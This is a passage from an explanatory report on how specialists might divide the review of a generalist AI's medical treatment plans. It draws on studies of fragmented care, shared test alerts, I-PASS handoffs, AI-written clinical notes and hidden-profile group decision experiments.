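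Communication is harder still when the doctors work for different organisations. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US public health system for military veterans, pays for many of its patients to see outside specialists under a 2018 law. It set up offices, standard procedures and an online record-sharing system to manage these referrals. *Coordinating Specialty Care Across Health Systems* (2026) reports a 2021 survey of VHA primary care doctors. Doctors who answered about VHA specialists rated coordination at 7.01 out of 10 on average, while those who answered about outside specialists rated it at 6.22. The largest gap was in data transfer. More than half of the second group marked the questions about direct communication with specialists as not applicable.

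Only 20.3% of the doctors in the first group and 12.7% in the second responded, and the survey measured their opinions rather than patients' health. Good relationships with specialists predicted a doctor's overall rating more strongly than data transfer did. Personal contact may make up for missing records, but doctors may also give higher marks to colleagues they know.

Specialists reviewing a generalist AI's answer can avoid most of these losses, because they can all see the whole answer. But the organisation still has to decide what to ask them. A cardiologist asked only whether a dose is correct may answer correctly and never mention a drug interaction. The reviewers' comments also have to reach someone who will change the plan.

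### Do patients with more doctors fare worse?

Patients who see many doctors tend to have worse outcomes, but sicker patients also see more doctors. Severity of illness is therefore a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both the number of doctors and the outcome. Patients with many doctors could do worse than patients with few even if every additional doctor helped them.

*Care Fragmentation, Quality, and Costs Among Chronically Ill Patients* (2015) tried to reduce this problem in a study of 506,376 privately insured people in the United States. It measured how concentrated each patient's care was by squaring each provider's share of the patient's costs and adding the squares. A patient with one doctor scores 1. If two doctors each account for half of the costs, the score is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, it is 0.82. Counting doctors would not distinguish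 between the last two patients.

The researchers then replaced each patient's own score with the average for the same primary care doctor's other patients. They subtracted this average from 1, so that a higher number meant more fragmented care. The patient's own illness does not affect this number, which is meant to capture the doctor's style of practice, including how readily the doctor involves others. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex and recorded illnesses, and compared the quarter of patients with the most fragmented care to the quarter with the least.

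| Outcome | Least fragmented quarter | Most fragmented quarter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one departure from recommended care | 25.9% | 32.8% |
| Preventable hospital admission | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Average cost of care | $5,854 | $10,396 |

The insurer's algorithm for finding gaps in care identified the departures from recommended practice. On these figures, about one more patient in 50 in the most fragmented group had a preventable admission.

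Some confounding probably remains, because sicker patients may cluster with certain doctors. Patients in the most fragmented group averaged 24 specialist visits, compared with 4 in the least fragmented group, and were more likely to have diabetes, heart disease or chronic lung disease. The doctors' styles alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. The adjustment can account for illnesses in the insurance records, but not for differences the records miss. The results were similar when the researchers used each patient's own score, so either confounding was small to begin with, or basing the score on the doctor's other patients removed little of it.

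The relative difference in cost, 78%, was much larger than the differences in quality. The researchers did not count duplicate tests, but they suggest that these may explain some of the difference in cost, since doctors who can't see an earlier result may order the test again. Studies of veterans looked at testing more directly. *Coordinating Specialty Care Across Health Systems* cites studies from before the 2018 law that link getting care both inside and outside the VHA to excessive testing, preventable admissions, prescriptions for high-risk drugs and deaths from opioid overdose. Here too, veterans who used both systems may have differed from those who used one.

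The finding about high-risk drugs suggests that divided prescribing can be dangerous, as in the three-drug case, but sharing patients may also make prescribing safer. *The association of prescriber prominence in a shared-patient physician network* (O'Malley, Meara and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies that linked sharing more patients with other doctors to less prescribing of risky drugs.

The two findings are compatible if the risk depends on how well the doctors know one another. Two doctors with many patients in common have more reason to talk and more chances to learn how the other works. In the Ontario study, information about an earlier visit was available 53% of the time if the current doctor had already received a report about that patient from the doctor who handled the visit, and 17% of the time otherwise. The gap may exist only because some doctors write more letters than others.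 Still, an organisation might do better to keep the same specialists together for reviewing many AI answers than to assemble a new group for each one.

Neither finding shows how much each additional prescriber adds to the risk of harm from drugs. To measure that, researchers would have to separate the effect of having more prescribers from the effect of taking more drugs. A patient with five prescribers probably takes more drugs than a patient with one, and each drug has its own side effects.

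### When two doctors receive the same warning

In most studies of fragmented care, doctors both lack information and are unsure who is responsible. The record system at a veterans' hospital in Houston let researchers study responsibility when the information did arrive. When an outpatient scan showed a serious abnormality, such as a possible tumour, the system sent an alert to the clinician who had ordered the scan. If that clinician was not the patient's regular primary care doctor but someone else, such as a trainee or a specialist, the system alerted the regular doctor too.

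In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues followed 1,196 of these alerts. They checked whether anyone had opened each alert within two weeks and whether anyone had acted on the result within four weeks. A response from either recipient counted.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 589 | 607 |
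| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Nobody acted on the result | 6.6% | 8.7% |

If two recipients worked independently and each failed to act on 6.6% of alerts, both would fail on the same alert about 0.4% of the time. The actual rate was 8.7%, about twenty times as high.

The evidence that a second recipient made follow-up worse is weaker. The difference between 6.6% and 8.7% could be due to chance, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the type of scan, the odds that nobody acted were about twice as high with two recipients (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48).

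The two groups also differed in who had ordered the scan. Trainees spent at most one day in the clinic every two weeks, and nobody opened 49% of the alerts for scans that trainees had ordered. But the trainees' absence doesn't easily explain why the second alert helped so little. Even if the person who ordered the scan ignored every alert, the regular doctor also received one, and regular doctors failed to act on only 6.6% of the alerts that went to them alone. Regular doctors may have paid less attention to scans that someone else had ordered.

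The researchers suggest that each recipient may have assumed that the other would act. When they phoned clinicians about results that seemed to have had no response, seven volunteered that someone else was responsible. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not ask everyone the question. Someone had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that led to no timely action, so unopened alerts were not the main obstacle. Of those 92 scans, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers.

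When a radiologist also spoke to a clinician, the odds that nobody acted were 88% lower. The conversation may have helped, but radiologists usually called about emergencies, which doctors would have treated more urgently anyway.

This study is a closer match than the referral surveys to a setup in which every specialist sees the AI's full answer. An organisation that sends the same plan to two reviewers cannot multiply their individual miss rates to find the chance that both miss an error. It also needs to name who must act. The clinicians in Houston had an easier task in one respect, because a radiologist had already found the abnormality and marked it as serious. Reviewers of an AI's plan would have to find the problem themselves.

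### Where diagnostic errors arise

Much goes wrong between doctors, but research on primary care suggests that this is not where most medical errors arise. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, examined 190 missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses at two large US health systems. Software searched the records of 212,165 visits for patients who unexpectedly entered hospital or returned for care within 14 days. Doctors then reviewed the visits it flagged, along with a sample of others, and recorded what had gone wrong.

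| Where the process failed | Share of the 190 errors |
|---|---|
| The visit between patient and clinician | 78.9% |
| Referral | 19.5% |
| The patient's part, such as an inaccurate history | 16.3% |
| Follow-up and tracking of results | 14.7% |
| Carrying out or interpreting tests | 13.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 43.7% of the errors involved several kinds of failure. During the visit, the most common problems were failing to order a necessary test, taking an inadequate history and examining the patient poorly. Problems with referral or follow-up contributed to between 37 and 65 of the 190 errors, or about a fifth to a third. In 19 of the 37 cases with a referral problem, the clinician had not contacted an appropriate expert. The difficulty in those cases was recognising that the patient needed a specialist, which comes before any referral letter is sent.

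But the method made failures between doctors harder to find. The reviewers judged each clinician only on information that was available or easy to obtain at the visit, so they would generally not have counted a diagnosis missed because a specialist's letter had never arrived. All but 13 of the 190 errors came from visits that the software had picked out, and the 14-day limit favoured mistakes with quick consequences. A lost recommendation might take months to cause harm. When a second reviewer classified a tenth of the cases, the two reviewers agreed only moderately on where the process had failed.

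Seeing another doctor can also reveal an error. In 85.8% of the cases, a different clinician saw the patient at the return visit, and about half of those clinicians came from another specialty. The second clinician often had an easier task because the symptoms had persisted or changed by then.

Knowing where an error arose is also not enough to tell whether it is within-field or cross-field. A doctor who mistakes pneumonia for a cold makes a within-field error, while one who fails to see that two colleagues' prescriptions are causing a patient's symptoms misses a cross-field error. The researchers could have classified both as arising during the visit. A lost scan report is a failure between doctors, but the report may describe a tumour that any lung specialist would recognise.

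The missed diagnoses included 11 cases of acute kidney failure, which was the harm in the three-drug case, and seven cases of medication side effects. The study does not report how many of these involved drugs from different prescribers. In the earlier calculation, once cross-field errors exceeded a tenth of all errors, they made up most of what review missed. These figures cannot show whether the share in primary care is above or below a tenth.

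Studies of hospital patients can also miss failures between departments. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two experienced internists searched patients' records for diagnostic errors and consulted other specialists when needed. Their review covered time in internal medicine and the emergency department but not temporary stays in other departments, so it could have missed errors that arose while another specialty was caring for the patient.

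The categories researchers use can hide cross-field errors too. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes a widely used scheme with seven stages: access to care, history, examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. None is specifically for conflicts between two specialists' advice. A reviewer who found such a conflict would have to file it under a stage such as assessment or follow-up, where it would be hard to tell apart from one doctor's mistake.

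A different method produced a different ranking in trauma care. *Breaking the silence* analysed ten years of conferences at which a hospital's staff discussed cases that had gone badly, and found that communication failures were the most common errors. The study covered all kinds of errors, including treatment errors, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the studies of diagnosis. Trauma teams also work under time pressure and depend heavily on speaking to one another.

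How the hospital identified errors probably mattered too. Staff from several disciplines agreed on what had gone wrong in each case. If a misunderstanding between team members had delayed a scan, they counted both the misunderstanding and the delay. A reviewer with only the patient's record might have seen that the scan was late but not that a misunderstanding had delayed it.

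## Do structured handoffs prevent errors?

Information also gets lost at the end of a shift, in a *handoff*, when one clinician passes information about a patient, and responsibility for them, to another. Night shifts are especially risky. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor has more patients than the day doctor, has never met most of them, and has fewer senior colleagues to ask. Many hospitals therefore give handoffs a fixed structure so that tired doctors don't have to remember what to mention.

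One of the most studied handoff structures is I-PASS, which paediatricians in the United States developed in the early 2010s and named for its five elements. Suppose a 70-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia, and the day doctor hands her over to the night doctor.

| Element | What the doctors tell each other |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is stable but needs watching. |
| Patient summary | She came in yesterday with pneumonia and is improving on antibiotics. She takes an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for her blood pressure. |
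| Action list | Read her kidney blood test when it comes back at 9 p.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If her oxygen level drops, call the senior doctor. If she asks for pain relief, give paracetamol and no NSAID. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points: improving pneumonia, a kidney test at 9 p.m., no NSAIDs. The day doctor corrects any mistakes. |

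Doctors often covered the first three elements before I-PASS existed, but rarely the last two, which protect the patient's kidneys in this example. The contingency plan includes a warning that a list of her drugs would not, and the synthesis confirms that the night doctor heard it. Both depend on the day doctor knowing that the three drugs are dangerous together. Without that knowledge, the day doctor could pass on the drug list and the night doctor could repeat it without a mistake, and the patient might still get ibuprofen.

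### The study in nine hospitals

For *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), researchers introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) attended a two-hour workshop, practised handoffs in role play for an hour and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors then watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals built the mnemonic's five elements into their handoff documents. The program also included a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. Because these changes were introduced together, the study cannot show how much the mnemonic contributed.

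At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and during the same calendar months after it. Nurses searched patients' records five days a week and asked staff about mistakes. Two physicians classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Incidents per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
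| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, while handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. Better handoffs should not affect harm that nobody could have prevented, and that rate (third row) barely changed. If the nurses had searched less thoroughly in the second period, they would probably have found fewer of these events too.

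The researchers compared each hospital only with its own past, not with hospitals that carried on as usual over the same months, so anything else that made the wards safer that year could account for part of the improvement. The hospitals started the programme in three waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the result. But the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had begun.

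Errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. The rate rose slightly at two of the others, though chance could explain those increases. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better communication did not always measurably reduce errors.

The last row of the table matters most for the three-drug problem. Medication errors made up almost half of all errors before the programme, and their small decline could be due to chance. The category covers every kind of medication error, including wrong doses, so it can't show what happened to harmful combinations, but it gives no sign that I-PASS helped with them.

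### The follow-up in 32 hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, tested whether the programme would work outside children's wards and with less money and supervision. They chose 32 hospitals from 80 applicants and gave each one outside coaches. Half of the hospitals used the programme in adult internal medicine. Senior doctors who watched the handoffs found that the share with all five elements rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones.

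The researchers asked residents at the end of each period on the ward how many of their patients had been harmed by a problematic handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3, a 47% drop in each.

That figure is larger than the 30% in the earlier study, but the earlier study counted preventable harm of every kind, while the second counted only harm that residents blamed on a handoff. The residents knew that their hospital had introduced the programme, may have forgotten some events, and left 41% of the surveys unanswered.

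The survey can also miss cross-field errors, because residents can report only harm that they noticed and traced to the handoff. If neither the day doctor nor the night doctor realised that a patient's drugs were damaging her kidneys, neither would have reported it. Reported harm could therefore fall sharply even if cross-field errors stayed as common as before.

Several of the researchers, including Starmer, own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. According to Harvard Medical School, the company works with about 50 hospitals. Starmer and colleagues say they designed the study before the company existed, and that statisticians with no involvement in the company analysed the data.

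### Trials that found no benefit for patients

Researchers in Argentina used a stronger design to test a Spanish version of I-PASS in six paediatric intensive care units. All the units began with their usual handoffs and switched to I-PASS at different times, in a random order, so during the rollout the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not. Handoffs became more complete, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after the switch. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.74 to 1.34, which is compatible with a reduction of a quarter but just excludes the 30% reduction from the nine-hospital study.

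Parent, LaGrone and colleagues used the same kind of design in intensive care units in 2018. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, PSNet's summary of the trial, reports that clinicians felt better prepared for their shifts after the training. It also reports that patients did not leave intensive care sooner, spend less time on ventilators or need breathing tubes put back in less often. However, a doctor can make an error, and even harm a patient slightly, without changing any of these measures.

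Surgeons have had similar results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 705 handoffs and found that after 18 months, eight of nine elements were still better than they had been before the intervention. Readmissions did not change significantly.

Several things could explain why the benefit disappears in these studies. Intensive care staff watch patients so closely that they may catch the effects of a poor handoff before it does harm. Detecting a difference in rare complications may take many more patients. Or improvements attributed to I-PASS in the earlier before-and-after studies might have happened anyway.

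Most research on handoffs is too weak to settle whether structured handoffs prevent errors. In *Daily handover in surgery* (2024), Ryan, McHugh and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of surgeons' shift changes. Of these, 38 compared the same department before and after a change, and only two were randomised trials. The studies scored an average of 12.3 on a 23-point scale of research quality. Together they measured 12 patient outcomes and found significant improvements in 7. All seven studies that used a mnemonic reported improvements, but three did no statistical test. Researchers still use the weaker before-and-after design, as in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a 2026 audit from Sudan.

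The evidence that structured handoffs convey more information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm. The strongest evidence that they reduce errors comes from general children's wards, and the randomised trials in intensive care do not support that claim.

### Handoffs between people with different training

In most of this research, residents handed patients to other residents in the same specialty. The night doctor could have done the day doctor's job and lacked only the facts about the patients. Specialists reviewing a generalist AI's answer can all read the same answer, but a cardiologist can't do a rheumatologist's job. A protocol that keeps facts from being lost solves a problem these reviewers need not have, and it includes no method for combining the facts.

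The move from an operating room to intensive care is a closer comparison, because the team handing over the patient has different training from the team taking over. *A partially structured postoperative handoff protocol improves communication* tested a protocol that required clinicians to talk at the bedside and follow a template. With the protocol, teams left out fewer of the 13 topics that observers tracked, but deaths and time in intensive care stayed the same, according to *OR-to-ICU Handoff-Specific Contributors to Diagnostic Errors and Uncertainty*, a report from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research. The researchers did not measure medical errors, so it is unclear whether the receiving team put the information together any better.

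Another common protocol, SBAR, asks the speaker for the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation. The last two matter for divided review because they require judgement as well as facts. *Effectiveness of Nursing Documentation Frameworks (SBAR, SOAP, and PIE)* summarises a study by Randmaa and colleagues in which one group of hospital staff learned SBAR and another did not. The trained staff rated communication between professional groups as more accurate than before, and reports of incidents involving communication errors fell. However, the researchers did not assign staff to the groups at random, and some of the groups' scores differed from the start. A longer version of SBAR begins with an introduction. Lazzari and Rabottini (2025) reviewed 29 studies in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, partly because the longer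 version's effect on outcomes was still uncertain.

Hospitals can also adapt a handoff's content to each specialty. Harvard Medical School gives the example of a patient summary with different details for intensive care nurses and orthopaedic surgeons. This makes the summary more useful to its readers, but it could hide cross-field errors. A summary for orthopaedic surgeons might leave out the patient's blood pressure drugs, which a surgeon needs to know about before prescribing an NSAID.

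### Handoff notes written by AI

A generalist AI could write its own handoffs to human reviewers. Researchers have tested how well language models summarise a patient's care for the next clinician, but they have usually assessed the text rather than tracked what happened to the patients.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write the note that goes with a patient from the emergency department to a hospital ward. Three emergency physicians compared its notes with physicians' notes for 50 patients. On a five-point safety scale, where 1 meant a risk to life, the AI's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. The reviewers scored the AI's notes as if nobody would correct them before use.

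The model seldom invented facts, and the few it did invent posed little risk. Its more serious mistakes were omissions and faulty logic. Of the 150 ratings, 13 gave the AI's notes a 2 for omissions and 11 gave a 2 for faulty logic. No physician's note scored that low on either. Faulty logic is the closest category to a cross-field error, because a note can state every fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. But the model was based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023 and could process only a few thousand words at once, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

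Later comparisons are more favourable. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the AI's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of other physicians' text.

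*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on what happens when sources disagree. The researchers had people look after simulated patients in a computer environment, interrupted them, and asked them to write a report for whoever took over. The reports often contained misremembered names and places, while the computer's log was accurate but incomplete. The researchers gave both to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and scored its summaries by how much work the false statements would create for a successor.

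| Source of the handoff report | Median cost of false statements |
|---|---|
| The participant alone | 135.7 |
| The small model, given the report and the log | 180.0 |
| The small model, after software had matched the facts and marked conflicts | 45.7 |

Without the software, the small model repeated people's mistakes and added its own. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer reasoning model, resolved the conflicts itself when given the report and the log directly, and scored as well as it did with the software. The study covered only 13 handoffs and did not test whether the reports helped anyone take over the task.

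Bishop and colleagues also sorted the clauses people had written. On average, 56% described the current state of the task, while 35% passed on knowledge that a successor would lack even if they could see that state perfectly, such as which approach worked or what to do first. The scoring did not count the second kind. A measure of handoff quality that counts only correct facts would likewise give a cardiologist no credit for adding "no NSAIDs".

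Tests of AI-written notes rarely separate patients who saw one specialist from those who saw several. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* selected its 50 test cases by how many specialists the emergency physicians had consulted: none in 20 cases, one in 20, and more than one in 10. With enough cases involving several specialists, researchers could measure whether an AI's summaries get worse as more specialties become involved.

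Most of these systems still include human checks. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, for example, nurses in Taiwan had to review and correct AI drafts before using them. But *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier research in which physicians missed some errors in such notes, and warns that reading many of them may tire reviewers. An AI's handoff could therefore mislead reviewers who treat it as a substitute for the full answer.

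### Adapting I-PASS to an AI's answer

An organisation could still borrow the structure of I-PASS to review a generalist AI. In the hypothetical, untested adaptation below, a cardiologist and then a rheumatologist review a treatment plan that includes an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and naproxen.

| Element | What it would require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | For each part, how bad a mistake would be and how soon it would do harm | A mistake in the drug treatment could injure the kidneys within weeks |
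| Patient summary | One account of the whole case and plan, the same for every reviewer | All diagnoses, all drugs and recent kidney tests |
| Action list | Each unfinished check, with the name of the person who must do it | The pharmacist checks the full list of drugs before the first dose |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What each part assumes about the others, and what to do if the assumption fails | The heart treatment assumes no NSAID. If the plan contains one, return it to the cardiologist |
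| Synthesis by receiver | The next reviewer restates the assumptions and applies them to their own part | The rheumatologist writes that naproxen is an NSAID, so the plan breaks the cardiologist's condition |

The action list assigns responsibility. At the Houston hospital, two doctors who received the same alert may each have left it to the other, and naming a person for every check would make that harder. The fourth element records the kind of assumptions that engineers write down in assume-guarantee reasoning.

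The synthesis, in which the receiver restates the message, would need the biggest change. In a hospital, the night doctor only has to repeat the message accurately. But a rheumatologist could accurately repeat "no NSAIDs" and then approve the naproxen without making the connection. The restatement helps only if the reviewer must also say whether their own part meets the condition and name the drug or decision that settles it.

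The reviewers' order matters too. The rheumatologist can check the cardiologist's assumptions against the joint treatment, and their own assumptions against the heart treatment that the cardiologist has already approved. If every reviewer does both, each pair of parts gets a check in both directions, but later reviewers have more to check. In a plan with ten parts, the last reviewer would make 18 of the 90 comparisons, and the first reviewer none.

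Someone also has to write the assumptions. The AI could draft them for every field at once, but if it overlooked an interaction when it wrote the plan, it may overlook it again when it lists the assumptions. Specialists could write their own lists before they see the AI's, which would give the organisation two chances to find the problem but take more of the specialists' time.

A trial of the adaptation would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant known within-field and cross-field errors in a set of AI-written plans, then randomly assign groups of specialists to ordinary split review or the structured version. They would compare how many errors of each kind the groups caught and how many sound plans they rejected. Counting how many reviewers filled in all five elements would not be enough, because handoffs in Argentina became more complete but preventable harm did not fall.

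## Do specialists combine what they know when they meet?

Specialists could meet to discuss the whole plan instead of handing it from one to the next. A cardiologist could then object to an NSAID as soon as a rheumatologist mentioned it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well groups pool what their members know, often with a task called a *hidden profile*. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that members know privately.

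### Why groups overlook what only one person knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven points favour A, four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Person X knows | a₁, a₂, a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| Person Y knows | a₁, a₄, a₅ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
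| Person Z knows | a₁, a₆, a₇ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| The group knows | All seven | All four |

Each person knows three points in favor of A and four in favor of B, and so prefers B. If they shared everything they knew, they would all prefer A.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to fall short of this for two reasons. First, people tend to remember and argue for points that support the option they already prefer, which here is B. Second, a point that all three people know has three chances of coming up, while a point that only one person knows has one. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each point they know, independently of the others. A point that everyone knows then comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a point that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 points for B and 2.5 for A, and each person learns only 1.2 new points for A.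 Each person then knows almost as many points for B as for A, 4 compared with 4.2.

Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the other two had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read about all four of A's faults but only a different two of his good qualities. These groups still had the complete description of A between them, but only 18% chose him.

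The researchers had told the students that other members might have different information. Even so, all seven groups that chose Candidate A when information was divided had at least two members who preferred him from the start. Where the descriptions steered everyone towards Candidate B, his support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after.

People in a discussion also repeat what everyone knows, and repetition itself is persuasive. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, had people listen alone to recordings about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good qualities and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Without repetition, listeners rated the better applicant at 60 out of 100 and the weaker one at 46. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good qualities and the better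 one's faults, the better applicant was rated at 55 and the weaker one at 56. Other listeners, warned to ignore repetitions, still rated the weaker applicant higher, by 60 to 55.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same analysis. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much private information its members mentioned, and at 0.25 with how much they focused the discussion on it. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures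 account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality between groups. Mentioning a private fact at all therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it, although careful groups may share more and also decide better for other reasons.

A group may choose badly even after sharing every fact, because people judge new facts in light of the view they already hold. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people part of the information about a hiring decision and then had them read a discussion that contained all of it. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. Nicholson and colleagues cite a more hopeful estimate that slightly more than half of groups would succeed if their members shared all their information.

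### What helps a group find the answer

The order of the discussion makes a large difference. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first.

People's beliefs about the task also matter. In Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Of the groups that believed the clues were sufficient to solve the case, 67% found the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed the clues were insufficient. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups in a hiring task to imagine that their decision had already turned out badly and to explain why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. Money seems to help less. *Information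 Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups with a financial incentive still chose the worse option most of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement helps groups. Stasser and Titus set up some groups so that members' preferences were split between the two weaker candidates. They expected the conflict to bring out more facts, but these groups did no better than the others. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later tested 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand than when they all preferred the same wrong candidate.

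Cross-field errors tend to produce the second situation. The cardiologist and the rheumatologist could both arrive at a meeting ready to approve the three-drug plan. If they began by giving their verdicts, they would hear two approvals and have little reason to keep talking. A chair could instead delay the verdicts and first ask what each part of the plan assumes about the other, or ask them to imagine that the plan has harmed the patient.

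### Medical teams that saw different interviews

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, used hidden profiles to study how medical teams reach a diagnosis. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern (a doctor in the first year of training) and a third-year medical student. Before the team met, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions, and others in only one. Each team diagnosed two cases. In half of the cases, the facts that appeared in only one version were crucial to the diagnosis.

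Suppose the patient were the one with numb feet who takes metformin for diabetes. All three team members might hear about the diabetes, but only the student might hear about the metformin. The student may not realise that the drug matters. The resident would know that metformin can cause a B12 shortage but might not think to ask whether the patient takes it, because diabetes already explains the numbness.

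Teams mentioned shared facts significantly more often than private ones. They also gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the crucial facts were private. The comparison cases contained private facts too, so the teams had trouble specifically when the right diagnosis depended on those facts.

Two earlier experiments tracked how information moved through such discussions. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave three-person teams two fictional cases and found that the teams raised shared facts earlier and more often than private ones. Team leaders repeated more information than the other members did, and repeated private facts at an increasing rate as the discussion went on.

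A second study with the same main title, by Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), measured the effect on the diagnosis. Teams were more accurate when they brought up more private facts, but not when they brought up more shared ones. Repeating facts already mentioned influenced which diagnosis the team favoured without making it more accurate. Leaders again asked more questions than other members, which gives some support to putting one person in charge of the whole.

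These results may not apply to every hospital team. Christensen and colleagues assembled their teams for the study, and the members could not ask the patient another question. Teams that work together every day might do better, or might have more settled habits about who speaks.

### Dividing facts and dividing expertise

The experiments also differ from a panel of specialists in that the participants did not represent different medical specialties. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) lists them as interns and medical students, joined by residents in two of the three experiments. They did differ in seniority, and the researchers divided the facts among them.

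| | What everyone has | What only some members have |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in the experiments | General medical training and some of the facts | The other facts |
| Specialists reviewing an AI's full answer | All the facts in the answer | The training to interpret certain facts |

The earlier calculation applies to expertise as well as facts. If only the cardiologist knows that the three drugs are dangerous together, only one person can raise the warning, while any of the specialists can raise a point they all understand. Expertise may also be harder to pass on than facts. A team that hears about the metformin can use that fact if anyone on it knows about B12. A rheumatologist who hears the cardiologist's warning may have to take it on trust, or weigh it against their own experience of patients who took all three drugs without trouble.

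Specialists do have the advantage of knowing each other's fields. People in a hidden profile experiment usually can't tell which of their facts are private, but a cardiologist knows that a rheumatologist hasn't trained in cardiology, and the rheumatologist knows whom to ask about the heart. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups exchanged more information and made better decisions when members knew who had information about what.

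Other evidence suggests that differences between members make sharing harder. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, but members shared less when they differed more in characteristics such as function or knowledge. Diverse groups may therefore share the least, even though they have the most to gain from sharing. Members shared more when the discussion was structured, for example by an instruction to go through all the information before deciding.

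None of these studies directly measured how often specialists catch cross-field errors by talking to each other. In communication complexity terms, the cardiologist needs to send only one bit to prevent the three-drug error, but the experiments show that people often fail to pass on even short, simple facts.

### Groups of language models

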